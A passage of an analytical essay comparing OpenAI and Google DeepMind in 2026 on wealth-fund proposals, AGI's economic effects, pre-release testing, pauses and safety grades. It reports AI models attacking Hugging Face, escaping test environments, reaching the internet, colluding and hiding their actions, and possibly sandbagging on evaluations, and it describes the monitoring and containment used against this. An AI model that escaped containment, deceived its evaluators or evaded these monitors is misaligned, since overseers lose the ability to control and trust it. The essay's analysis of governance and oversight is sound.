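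The critics in Goldman's headline charged instead that the ideas are a cover for "regulatory nihilism". On this view, a company can talk about distant economic reforms while avoiding rules that would bind it now. Gardels also suspects that large technology companies serve themselves, but he considers the paper more ambitious than anything politicians had offered. Both judgements can be right, because OpenAI's motives don't determine whether a public wealth fund would work.

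### What Altman has said about shared ownership

OpenAI's paper leaves open who would pay into the fund, but Altman is more specific in a separate proposal that Gardels quotes. Companies above a certain valuation would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares that would go into the fund.

A levy of this kind would slowly add up to a large stake. Suppose a company gives the fund new shares each year equal to 2.5% of all its shares after the issue, and the fund never sells. Each payment dilutes everyone's existing shares, including the fund's. After *n* years the fund owns 1 − 0.975ⁿ of the company, which is about 5% after two years and 22% after ten. It would own more than half after 28 years.

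Altman has also suggested a one-off gift of 5% of OpenAI to a fund that would pay dividends to the government and to citizens. *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post, quotes the Financial Times on the proposal. He wanted every leading AI company to do the same and argued, the newspaper reported, that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the upside of AI. Miller (2026) wrote in June, in *OpenAI Proposes Public Wealth Fund to Share AI Profits with Americans*, that OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a donation of 1% to 5%.

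The blogger calls the offer a bad bargain that either rests on hype or falls far short of covering the damage AI may do. Each person's share would be small. For every $1 trillion a company is worth, a 5% stake is $50 billion, or about $150 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. At a 4% return, that pays each person about $6 a year. A fund would need about $102 trillion in assets to pay everyone $12,000 a year at the same return.

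Altman's levy would raise much more, mainly because it would apply to large companies in general. If companies together worth $60 trillion paid it for ten years and their value stayed the same, the fund would own about $13.4 trillion of shares. An annual payout of 4% would give each American about $1,600 a year. That is noticeable but a small fraction of a living income, so the proposal depends on AI making those companies far more valuable.

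The blogger also calls the incentives perverse. One likely problem is that a government that earns dividends from AI companies has a reason to protect their profits, even when it should regulate them more strictly. Taxes on profits raise the same worry, but owning shares gives the government a more direct interest.

US senator Bernie Sanders sees public ownership as a way to gain control over the companies. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an article published by his office, describes legislation that would give the federal government voting shares and equal representation on each company's board. The government could then block decisions that harm citizens, and a sovereign wealth fund would share the returns. Sanders quotes OpenAI's wealth fund proposal as an endorsement of the idea. This overstates OpenAI's support, because OpenAI suggested a diversified fund that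 would pay dividends, and the passage he quotes contains nothing about owning half the company or having seats on its board.

Altman was interested in sharing the gains from AI before the paper was published, and he has moved between several ways of doing it. He has discussed taxing robots to pay for a universal basic income (UBI), and "universal basic compute" (UBC), in which everyone would receive a share of a powerful AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. In recent statements, he favours ownership. If the institute really did prefer UBC to UBI, it would be agreeing with Altman.

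### Income or control of the capital

Whether Altman's plan counts as UBC depends on how directly citizens have to own the assets. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), by Phil Trammell and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI, sorts such proposals by how much control people would gain over capital, meaning the machines, companies and other assets that produce income.

A UBI gives people money but no ownership, so they can influence companies only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate those companies. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state holds shares on its citizens' behalf and keeps receiving dividends even if a company moves abroad. UBC lets citizens hold the shares themselves. The most extreme option Trammell and Ho imagine is giving people legal title to physical equipment, along with a "kill switch" that can shut it down. They include this partly to illustrate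 the principle, and they acknowledge the immense risks.

| Control over capital | Type of scheme | Closest ideas from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Voluntary giving by the rich | None |
| Very limited | UBI | The DeepMind paper's negative income tax |
| More | Sovereign wealth fund | OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund; Altman's levy; the 5% gift |
| More still | UBC | Altman's levy, if the shares went into personal accounts |
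| Most | UBC with kill switches | None |

The negative income tax fits Trammell and Ho's classification only roughly, because they classify payments to everyone and it goes only to people on low incomes. It can be grouped with UBI because recipients get cash and no assets. OpenAI's fund is more like Alaska's, which pays dividends to residents, than Norway's, which finances public services.

By this classification, Altman's published plans are for a wealth fund. They would count as UBC in the stricter sense only with a change like the one Gardels suggests, which would give each citizen an investment account. Under a looser definition, they already qualify because everyone would have a stake in a common fund. Gardels cares about how widely shares are owned because the richest 10% of Americans own 93% of them.

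The DeepMind paper starts with income support and OpenAI emphasises ownership, which is nearly the opposite of what Techgear's claim suggests. The case for preferring ownership is mostly political. Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that governments support their citizens partly because they need their work. Workers can strike, and industrial economies needed people who could read and lived close together, which also helped them organise. If machines do all the work, people lose that leverage and a future government could stop income support.

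Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already make large payments to retired and disabled people whose labor has little market value, and such support could continue indefinitely. A wealth fund isn't fully safe from politicians either, because the government manages it and could change who receives the money.

Trammell and Ho offer several reasons why a government that wants citizens to own capital might give them assets rather than cash to buy shares. Many people would save too little or invest badly. Widely spread ownership might also protect everyone, including those who own nothing, from a few very rich people gaining too much political power. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of individuals, or buy into private companies closed to small investors.

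The last point matters for AI because ordinary savers have had little chance to buy shares in the leading labs while they were private. A UBI recipient who wanted a stake in those companies would have struggled to get one at any price, whereas a public fund could negotiate for one.

A government could also combine the two labs' ideas by using a wealth fund to pay for a negative income tax, since a fund does not have to pay everyone the same amount. In the household example, the negative income tax costs $19,000 a year for four people, which a fund with $475,000 in assets could cover at a 4% return. Those who had lost their earnings would receive more than they would from an equal dividend.

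### When would people feel the effects?

*How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines what has to happen before better AI changes wages, jobs and companies. The institute also lists the October essay as *The Economics of Intelligence*. Imas explained the argument in a Substack post on 5 November, writing that AI agents have improved exponentially while the broader economy "seems almost remarkably unchanged".

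Imas says part of the explanation is that researchers have been studying AI agents one at a time, while economic change comes from organisations that compete with each other. He distinguishes competence, which is skill at individual tasks such as coding or mathematics, from coordination, which is the ability of agents to work together. A company could have an agent that writes excellent code and still need people to divide the work, pass on information and notice when two parts of a project conflict.

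Imas expects the economic changes to depend on whether AI agents' competence or their ability to cooperate passes a critical level first. Agents could become "supercompetent", "supercooperative" or both, and he and his co-authors reserve the term artificial superintelligence for agents that are both. He thinks the most visible transformation may come from coordination, which most benchmarks don't measure.

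One reason is AI's effect on company size. The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because organising work internally is sometimes cheaper than buying it in a market. As a firm grows, it gets harder to manage, and eventually buying from outside becomes cheaper. Imas calls this limit the "Coasian ceiling". If AI agents can coordinate very large amounts of work, the ceiling rises and companies could grow far beyond their present size.

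If companies became much larger, the case for public ownership would be stronger, because a small group of shareholders could receive more of the economy's income. A diversified fund like the one OpenAI proposed would also make more sense than a stake in a few AI labs, since the companies that gain the most might be those that use AI to expand into other industries.

The essay also brings the labs' definitions of AGI closer together. Imas says that he and his co-authors, who include Shane Legg, define thresholds such as minimal AGI by how they transform the economy. For this purpose, Legg is using an economic standard, as OpenAI does, although his is based on AI's effects on the economy and OpenAI's on how AI's work compares with people's.

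Imas expects the effects of AI to show up in wages before employment or market structure. This may be because employers can hold back pay rises long before they are ready to reorganise the business or dismiss people. This order affects which policies would help first.

Suppose someone's annual pay falls from $20,000 to $14,000. The negative income tax in the household example would raise their payment from $2,000 to $5,000, replacing half of the loss. The UBI would stay at $12,000, and the return on the stake would stay at $4,000 unless share prices had already risen. OpenAI's automatic safety nets could respond as quickly as the negative income tax, but only if they were triggered by falling wages and not just by rising unemployment.

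## Who should test frontier models, and should the labs slow down?

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both want outsiders to test frontier models before release, and leaders of both have said the industry may have to slow down. Demis Hassabis has published the more detailed plan for testing. OpenAI has asked for checks that start earlier, during training, and has publicly paused some of its own work twice. The pauses make it hard to describe OpenAI simply as hasty, but they don't show that it is the more careful company, because they followed security failures and a worrying test result.

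### How Hassabis's standards body would work

Hassabis proposes in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for AI, modelled on Wall Street's FINRA. The federal government would supervise it, and AI companies would probably pay most of its costs. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that he wants independent members to hold a majority.

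The plan has six main steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. A model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model, and its developer as a frontier lab.
2. Frontier labs voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests each model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories help with tests that affect national security.
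4. The body updates the tests, perhaps every three months. At first it consults the labs about them, but later it writes its own and keeps them secret.
5. Once the procedure has proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass before anyone can deploy it in the US market.
6. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body coordinates a slowdown among the frontier labs.

The body would also encourage labs to protect their systems from intruders, vet important staff and spend enough on safety research. It would check that models write out their reasoning in a form people can read. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue for something similar.

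In June, with no such body in place, the Trump administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight. The company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, and Axios reports that there was no established procedure for doing so. OpenAI then agreed to limit GPT-5.6 at first to government-vetted partners. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" and wanted the new body to start work within months, ideally before the end of 2026.

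### Why the tests should be secret

Hassabis wants secret tests to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns the questions in a test instead of the behaviour the test is meant to measure. Suppose a public test puts a model in 200 situations where it could deceive its user, and it does so in 40. The developer could train the model on those 40 until it behaves well in all 200. Its failure rate on the test would fall from 20% to zero, but it might still deceive the user in 30 out of 200 new situations of the same kind.

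A low score is the good result on tests of dangerous abilities, so a developer could get one by training a model to refuse the exact questions on a biological weapons test, even if the model still answers similar ones. This can happen without dishonesty, because public test questions tend to end up in training data.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Outside researchers can't check whether a secret test is any good, and a company that fails one will find it harder to dispute the result. The body would also have to run the tests on computers it controls, since a company that ran them itself could record the questions. Hassabis's plan allows for this by giving the body enough money for large-scale computing.

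Even a secret test can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI had concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra deliberately underperforming, and a standards body with 30 days and less knowledge of the model would struggle more.

### Objections to the plan

The first worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it is meant to control. Companies would fund this body, help write its first tests and employ many of the people qualified to work for it. Marcus, in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, was "thrilled" by the proposal and especially pleased that it mentioned independent experts. He doesn't want the government and large technology companies to make these decisions alone, partly because the US government was considering taking a stake in AI companies. If the government accepted shares in OpenAI, as Altman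 has suggested, it would be supervising tests of products made by a company it partly owned.

A majority of independent board members would help, but the companies could still put pressure on the body through its budget. A compulsory levy would reduce that pressure, but Hassabis doesn't propose one. He also doesn't say who would decide when the tests were good enough to be mandatory. If the companies had much influence over that decision, the voluntary stage could last a long time.

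Enforcement is weakest at that stage, because a lab could fail the tests and release its model anyway. Hassabis expects the "frontier" label to carry prestige, which gives companies some reason to take part. But a company may not accept a month's delay for that prestige when a competitor is about to release a better model.

The plan also has limited reach outside the United States. It could cover any frontier model, wherever its developer is based and whether or not people can download it, but the only penalty is exclusion from the US market. That penalty matters much less to a foreign developer who publishes a model for free than to a company selling a service to Americans, because copies of the free model will circulate whatever the body decides. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models that no government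 controls. He hopes the American body will lead to shared international standards, but the essay doesn't explain how to persuade other countries to adopt them.

The exemption for models below the frontier creates another gap. Hassabis wants the body to update its thresholds as AI improves. If it raises them each time, a model that needed testing one year could be exempt the next without becoming any safer. The body could avoid this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, alongside the moving one for general performance.

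The most serious limitation is probably that the tests come just before release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company's models were undergoing internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face in July. A check that starts 30 days before release can't prevent an accident in the laboratory months earlier.

### What OpenAI has asked governments to do

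OpenAI called for international oversight before Hassabis published his plan. In a June memo, Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes the memo and notes that it followed a similar statement from Anthropic.

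Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who praised Hassabis's framework when it appeared in July. He therefore already supported the plan when the DeepMind Institute republished it in September. Reports that presented the institute as OpenAI's opponent did not mention his support.

Pachocki (2026) went further than Hassabis on one point by calling for "widely mandated safety bars for continued development" in *An Alien Mind*, an essay he published three days after Astra's release. Third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these bars. He doesn't call this licensing, but it would work much like it, because a lab that hadn't met the standard would have to stop scaling up its models. Hassabis's final stage is also like a licence, but for deploying a finished model.

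OpenAI applied the idea to itself on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that a developer should have to produce structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries, since new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

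In October, OpenAI asked governments to strengthen the public institutions that evaluate models before deployment and to support independent assessments. This is close to Hassabis's proposal, although OpenAI emphasises public bodies and he prefers an industry-funded body. OpenAI also wanted governments to change companies' incentives so that labs could slow down together, and promised detailed proposals on pacing "soon".

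Some of that detail came on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Greg Brockman and the company. Constantin (2026) summarises the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. AI labs would agree on a series of capability thresholds, and a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

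OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely options. Monitorability tends to fall as perplexity falls.

Perplexity would still be an awkward basis for an agreement. Scores are comparable only if every lab uses the same text and allows for differences in how its models divide text into tokens. A lab could report a worse score than its model can achieve to stay within a limit. The measure also describes the base model, so it could miss abilities gained in later training. An agreement would need an independent tester with its own secret text, which Hassabis's standards body could provide.

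Constantin points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Hassabis's plan is clearer about testing but just as vague about a slowdown. In his essay, he assigns the standards body to coordinate one but doesn't explain what would trigger it, how long it would last or how anyone would verify it.

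| Proposal in 2026 | When the check happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, July | Up to 30 days before release | A US standards body |
| Pachocki, 6 September | Before development continues | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies |
| Dario Amodei, 12 September | Throughout training and afterwards | Outside evaluators working inside each company |
| OpenAI, October | Before deployment | Public institutions and independent assessors |
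| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Before a model passes each capability threshold | Not specified |

### Amodei's call for a slower pace

Anthropic's chief executive did more than anyone to put a slowdown in the news that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first is that AI had begun to help build its successors, which made progress much faster from about the summer. The second is the Hugging Face attack, which he saw as a warning of what a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do. He worried that in six to twelve months such a group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

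Amodei's plan has three parts. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees, so that they could check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Amodei notes that this would need government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", probably a reference to competition law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

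Amodei wants companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, which goes further than the slower releases that press accounts described. A lab could release models less often and still develop them just as quickly, which would do little about AI that speeds up its own development. He agrees that training and technical progress should continue, and argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

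Constantin reports that Legg called the idea of slower releases "worth considering" and "interesting directionally". These remarks are friendly but cautious and don't commit Google to anything. Hassabis had gone further in July by including a coordinated slowdown in his framework.

Altman and Elon Musk also reacted favourably. In *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Kanchwala reports that Altman supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards and said that pacing does not mean stopping innovation. Altman also warned against losing control of powerful systems and against concentrating power over AI in a few hands. On this evidence, his support was at least as strong as Legg's. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called it a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing them to accelerate.

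The agreement began before Amodei's essay. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety among the signatories.

#### Why a lab may not slow down alone

Many people in the industry want a slower pace but haven't adopted one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two parties who act in their own interest both end up worse off.

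Suppose two labs each value a joint slowdown at 3 points and a race at 1. If only one slows down, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Each lab gains a point by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1 point instead of 3. A promise to slow down if the other does could solve this, but only if each lab can check that the other is keeping it. Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make that checking possible.

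The comparison is imperfect because a lab that loses control of its own model also suffers. If that danger is large enough, a lab can be better off slowing down even if its competitors don't. But labs face enormous economic pressure not to slow down, and some OpenAI staff doubted that individual restraint would be enough. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

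#### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit Anthropic. This incentive doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, and it can't explain Altman's support, since Karpf thinks Anthropic was beating OpenAI. But it strengthens the case for having someone other than the labs set the terms.

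In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments. The assembly would have a better claim to speak for the public than a board of prize-winning computer scientists. But it would need technical help to judge whether a model was safe, and some way to make companies and governments follow its decisions. Hassabis's body could supply the technical help, and he accepts that technologists shouldn't settle the larger economic and philosophical questions alone.

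### What OpenAI did

OpenAI's actions in 2026 include both real interruptions and a quick release.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's action |
|---|---|
| July | Stops frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, after the Hugging Face attack |
| 7 August | Announces that Astra may have "Critical" cyber capabilities and slows its development |
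| 18 August | Discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment |
| 1 September | Confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | Releases Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 18 November | Publishes its safeguards for each stage from training to release |

"Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules required the company to slow development until it had suitable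 safeguards.

#### The August pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest account of the first pause. The company stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. Many other research jobs remained paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

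OpenAI used the time to expand its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. In the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't rule out a serious security violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, an expense that continues after the delay ends.

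Even so, OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it first warned that the model might be at the Critical level, and two days after it confirmed that it was. Britain's AI Security Institute didn't have time to complete all its tests. This is the best evidence for calling OpenAI hasty. A standards body with a full 30 days might have given outside testers longer, although Hassabis proposed "up to" 30 days and participation would be voluntary at first.

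The pause also doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI's research overall. Fortune (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record high in mid-August, around the time OpenAI disclosed the pause. AI agents were doing more of the work, although people still set priorities and decided whether to scale or pause systems. OpenAI could run more small experiments while pausing its largest training runs, and some of those experiments may have been safety research. But Amodei's first concern was that AI was accelerating its own development, and a two-week pause in one kind of training did little to slow that.

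#### What Pachocki said about slowing down

Pachocki acknowledged this tension. He wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but that greatly accelerating such research isn't necessarily right for the field as a whole. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

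Pachocki's main argument for speed is that developers need capable, well-aligned models to protect computer systems from other people's AI, and a lab that falls behind may be unable to build them. He thinks this argument has limits and shouldn't become "an excuse for recklessness". TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes that his essay didn't announce an immediate slowdown.

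#### The September pause and the November safeguards

Two weeks later, on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and it resumed on 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. This pause was broader than the one in August. OpenAI called for safety documentation on 28 September, so it proposed a condition for continuing frontier training while its own training was paused. Constantin quotes OpenAI as later saying that the pause had "a real competitive cost".

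*Managing frontier AI risk* divides OpenAI's safeguards into three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to customers. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. During research, models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. Training stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese-language report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Staff can also order a research job to stop, which cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

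These measures address the July and September failures more directly than a test before release would. But they are OpenAI's own rules, and the company can change them. Pachocki's mandatory standards, or Amodei's embedded evaluators, would let someone outside OpenAI check that it followed the rules.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and neither stopped all of OpenAI's work. They gave the company time to repair its safeguards, but they were far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks alignment research could use.

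### Was DeepMind more cautious?

In his framework, Hassabis asks labs to share their models with a new body, but he doesn't commit Google DeepMind to any step before that body exists. He announces no pause in the essay, and Legg's reported comments on Amodei's plan don't mention one. By contrast, OpenAI described its pauses in some detail, and Anthropic promised to admit evaluators without waiting for its competitors. DeepMind may have delayed training runs or releases without announcing it, so it's hard to judge from these statements how cautious it has been.

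DeepMind also had reason to be careful, because Gemini's escape from a testing environment resembled the Hugging Face attack. Constantin reports that in August a DeepMind executive linked spending on AI to machines that improve themselves, so OpenAI wasn't the only lab thinking about such research.

The labs' policies therefore don't fit the picture of a cautious DeepMind and a hasty OpenAI. Altman supported Hassabis's standards body, both labs' leaders accept that a coordinated slowdown may be necessary, and OpenAI wants checks to begin earlier in a model's development. The labs' actions support only the half of the picture about OpenAI, which released Astra very soon after rating it Critical, and whose two pauses both came after its models had got past security controls. There is no comparable record of DeepMind's decisions about its own models, and Hassabis's plan for testing everyone's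 models, though well argued, doesn't show how DeepMind treats its own.

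## Do outside assessments support the contrast?

In the broadest independent comparison of the two labs in 2026, both received mediocre safety grades, with OpenAI slightly ahead. That doesn't support the picture of a careful DeepMind and a reckless OpenAI. The comparison has real weaknesses, including evidence that ends three months before Astra's release. But at least three DeepMind safety researchers left in 2026, one of them over a military contract, which gives further reason to doubt the lab's reputation for caution.

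### How the AI Safety Index graded the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July. The index covers nine AI companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators from research papers, model documentation, benchmark results and a survey that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered. Seven outside experts used this evidence to grade each company from A to F in six domains. They included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford. Each final score is an average of the experts' grades.

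Anthropic came first with a C+ and a score of 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI got a C with 2.28 and Google DeepMind a C with 2.01. The shared grade is a little misleading, because a C covers scores from 2.0 to just under 2.3, which puts OpenAI near the top of the range and DeepMind near the bottom. In the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI got a C+ and DeepMind a C.

OpenAI scored at least as high as DeepMind in every domain. Both received a B- for information sharing and a C+ for risk assessment. Within that C+, OpenAI had the highest score of all nine companies because it ran more kinds of tests and worked with more outside testers. OpenAI's grades were one step higher than DeepMind's for safety frameworks (C+ against C), governance and accountability (C against C-) and existential safety (D+ against D), which covers a company's plans for preventing a catastrophe.

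The experts also criticize the two labs for similar reasons. At OpenAI, executives can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews a model's risks. At DeepMind, it is unclear whether anyone could stop a release without the executives' agreement. The experts want both labs to define their danger thresholds in measurable terms and to stop taking legislative positions that conflict with their stated safety commitments. They credit OpenAI with strong external testing, and DeepMind with extending its safety framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and the risks of using a model internally before release.

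The experts also found that both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, like Anthropic and Meta, had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to certain dangerous abilities. Some of the new pledges depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that these voluntary promises were eroding before governments had put anything durable in their place. A weaker pledge gives outsiders less to hold a company to, though the company may still pause voluntarily, as OpenAI did with some work in August and September.

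The experts question how much the industry relies on monitoring chains of thought, because "detection is not prevention." That is too strong, since a monitor can prevent harm if it stops an agent in time. But it is a fair warning to both sides of the argument about readable reasoning, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan as well as OpenAI, because people may be able to read a model's reasoning and still not know how to fix the model.

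### How much weight the grades can bear

The index is out of date for judging the events of September. Its evidence stops at 3 June, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Demis Hassabis published his framework and OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI might score lower in a new edition for the attack and the quick release, or higher for the pauses and for disclosing that Astra was harder to monitor. It might also gain credit for introducing a review before staff use a new model, because the experts had asked for one.

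The labs' scores differ by 0.27, or about 1.9 grade points in total across the seven graders. If two of them had graded DeepMind a full letter higher in every domain, it would have overtaken OpenAI. Each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within a domain, and the individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the experts disagreed. It is more cautious to conclude that the experts saw no clear difference between the labs than that OpenAI is safer.

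The overall score also includes things that have little to do with haste, such as watermarking, user privacy and protection for whistleblowers. Watermarking is one of the two achievements that the index highlights for DeepMind. Ten of the 37 indicators are about sharing information, so a lab that takes precautions without publishing them, as DeepMind may, will score lower than one that describes the same precautions in detail.

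The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, organised an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. Companies score higher on one indicator for endorsing that statement and on another for answering the publisher's survey. These indicators could lower the marks of companies that disagree with the nonprofit, but they give it no obvious reason to prefer OpenAI to DeepMind.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves in use. That takes a different kind of test. In December, Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported on one that looks at how models behave as autonomous agents. The difference it stresses is between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the rest. Open-weight models did worst. Astra and Gemini are both closed models,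 so that finding doesn't separate OpenAI from Google.

### DeepMind's criticism of OpenAI in 2025

DeepMind researchers had criticised OpenAI's approach to safety well before the institute existed. In April 2025 they published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 145-page paper whose authors include Shah, Dragan and Shane Legg. TechCrunch reported that the researchers considered OpenAI too optimistic about automating alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Using AI for that work requires knowing that the AI is trustworthy, which is the problem the research is supposed to solve.

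DeepMind and OpenAI differed in degree, because the plan in DeepMind's paper also relied on AI systems to help people check other AI systems. Outside experts had doubts about the paper. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told TechCrunch that AGI was too poorly defined to evaluate scientifically. Matthew Guzdial, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, saw no evidence that AI could improve itself in the way the paper warned about.

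Guzdial's objection has held up poorly. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was citing AI's contribution to building its successors as a reason to slow down, and Jakub Pachocki was writing that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI. That makes DeepMind's question about automated alignment research more urgent than it was in 2025. Khlaaf's objection has held up better, as was clear from the argument over whether Astra is AGI.

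Relations between the two labs' safety researchers have been friendlier than the 2025 criticism suggests. A few months after it, Shah, Dragan and Legg signed a paper on readable reasoning with Pachocki.

### Why safety researchers left DeepMind

Two days before the DeepMind Institute opened, former DeepMind researcher Bilal Chughtai wrote publicly that AI "has the potential to kill us all" and that time to prevent this might be running out. Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could ‘kill all humans’* (2026) reports that he had worked on AGI safety and alignment. He announced his resignation on 14 September, but according to his LinkedIn profile he had left in July, so his departure can't have been a response to the institute or to Astra.

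The fullest account of Chughtai's reasons is in Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*. He thinks researchers know very little about how to train AI systems to want what people want, and that models are gaining abilities faster than this knowledge improves. His example of what could go wrong was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, not anything at Google. He asked AI companies in general to race less, accept more transparency and coordinate their pace.

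His worry did include Google. Phoenix's *又一位研究员发布离职警告 谷歌前员工：AI可能害死所有人* (2026), which follows a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that he had watched AI develop first-hand there and was very concerned about its default course. He remained optimistic that people could make AI safe. His LinkedIn profile listed his new employer as BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that trains people in AI safety. Google had not responded to a request for comment when the article appeared.

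Josh Engels, from DeepMind's AGI safety team, had left about three weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kanchwala reports that Engels had enjoyed his work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Engels thinks nobody yet knows how to make AI systems safe enough to build their own successors, and cites cases of models colluding, hacking companies and concealing what they had done. At METR he plans to study how misalignment arises during training and whether existing safeguards are adequate.

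Neither man accused DeepMind of being less careful than its competitors. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for both OpenAI and Anthropic and resigned from Anthropic that month, accused both companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards superintelligence. On carefulness, the departures slightly favour DeepMind, though people who leave a company on good terms may be reluctant to criticise it. They mainly show that some of the people who knew DeepMind's safety work best didn't think it was enough, given the speed of the whole industry.

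#### The dispute over military use

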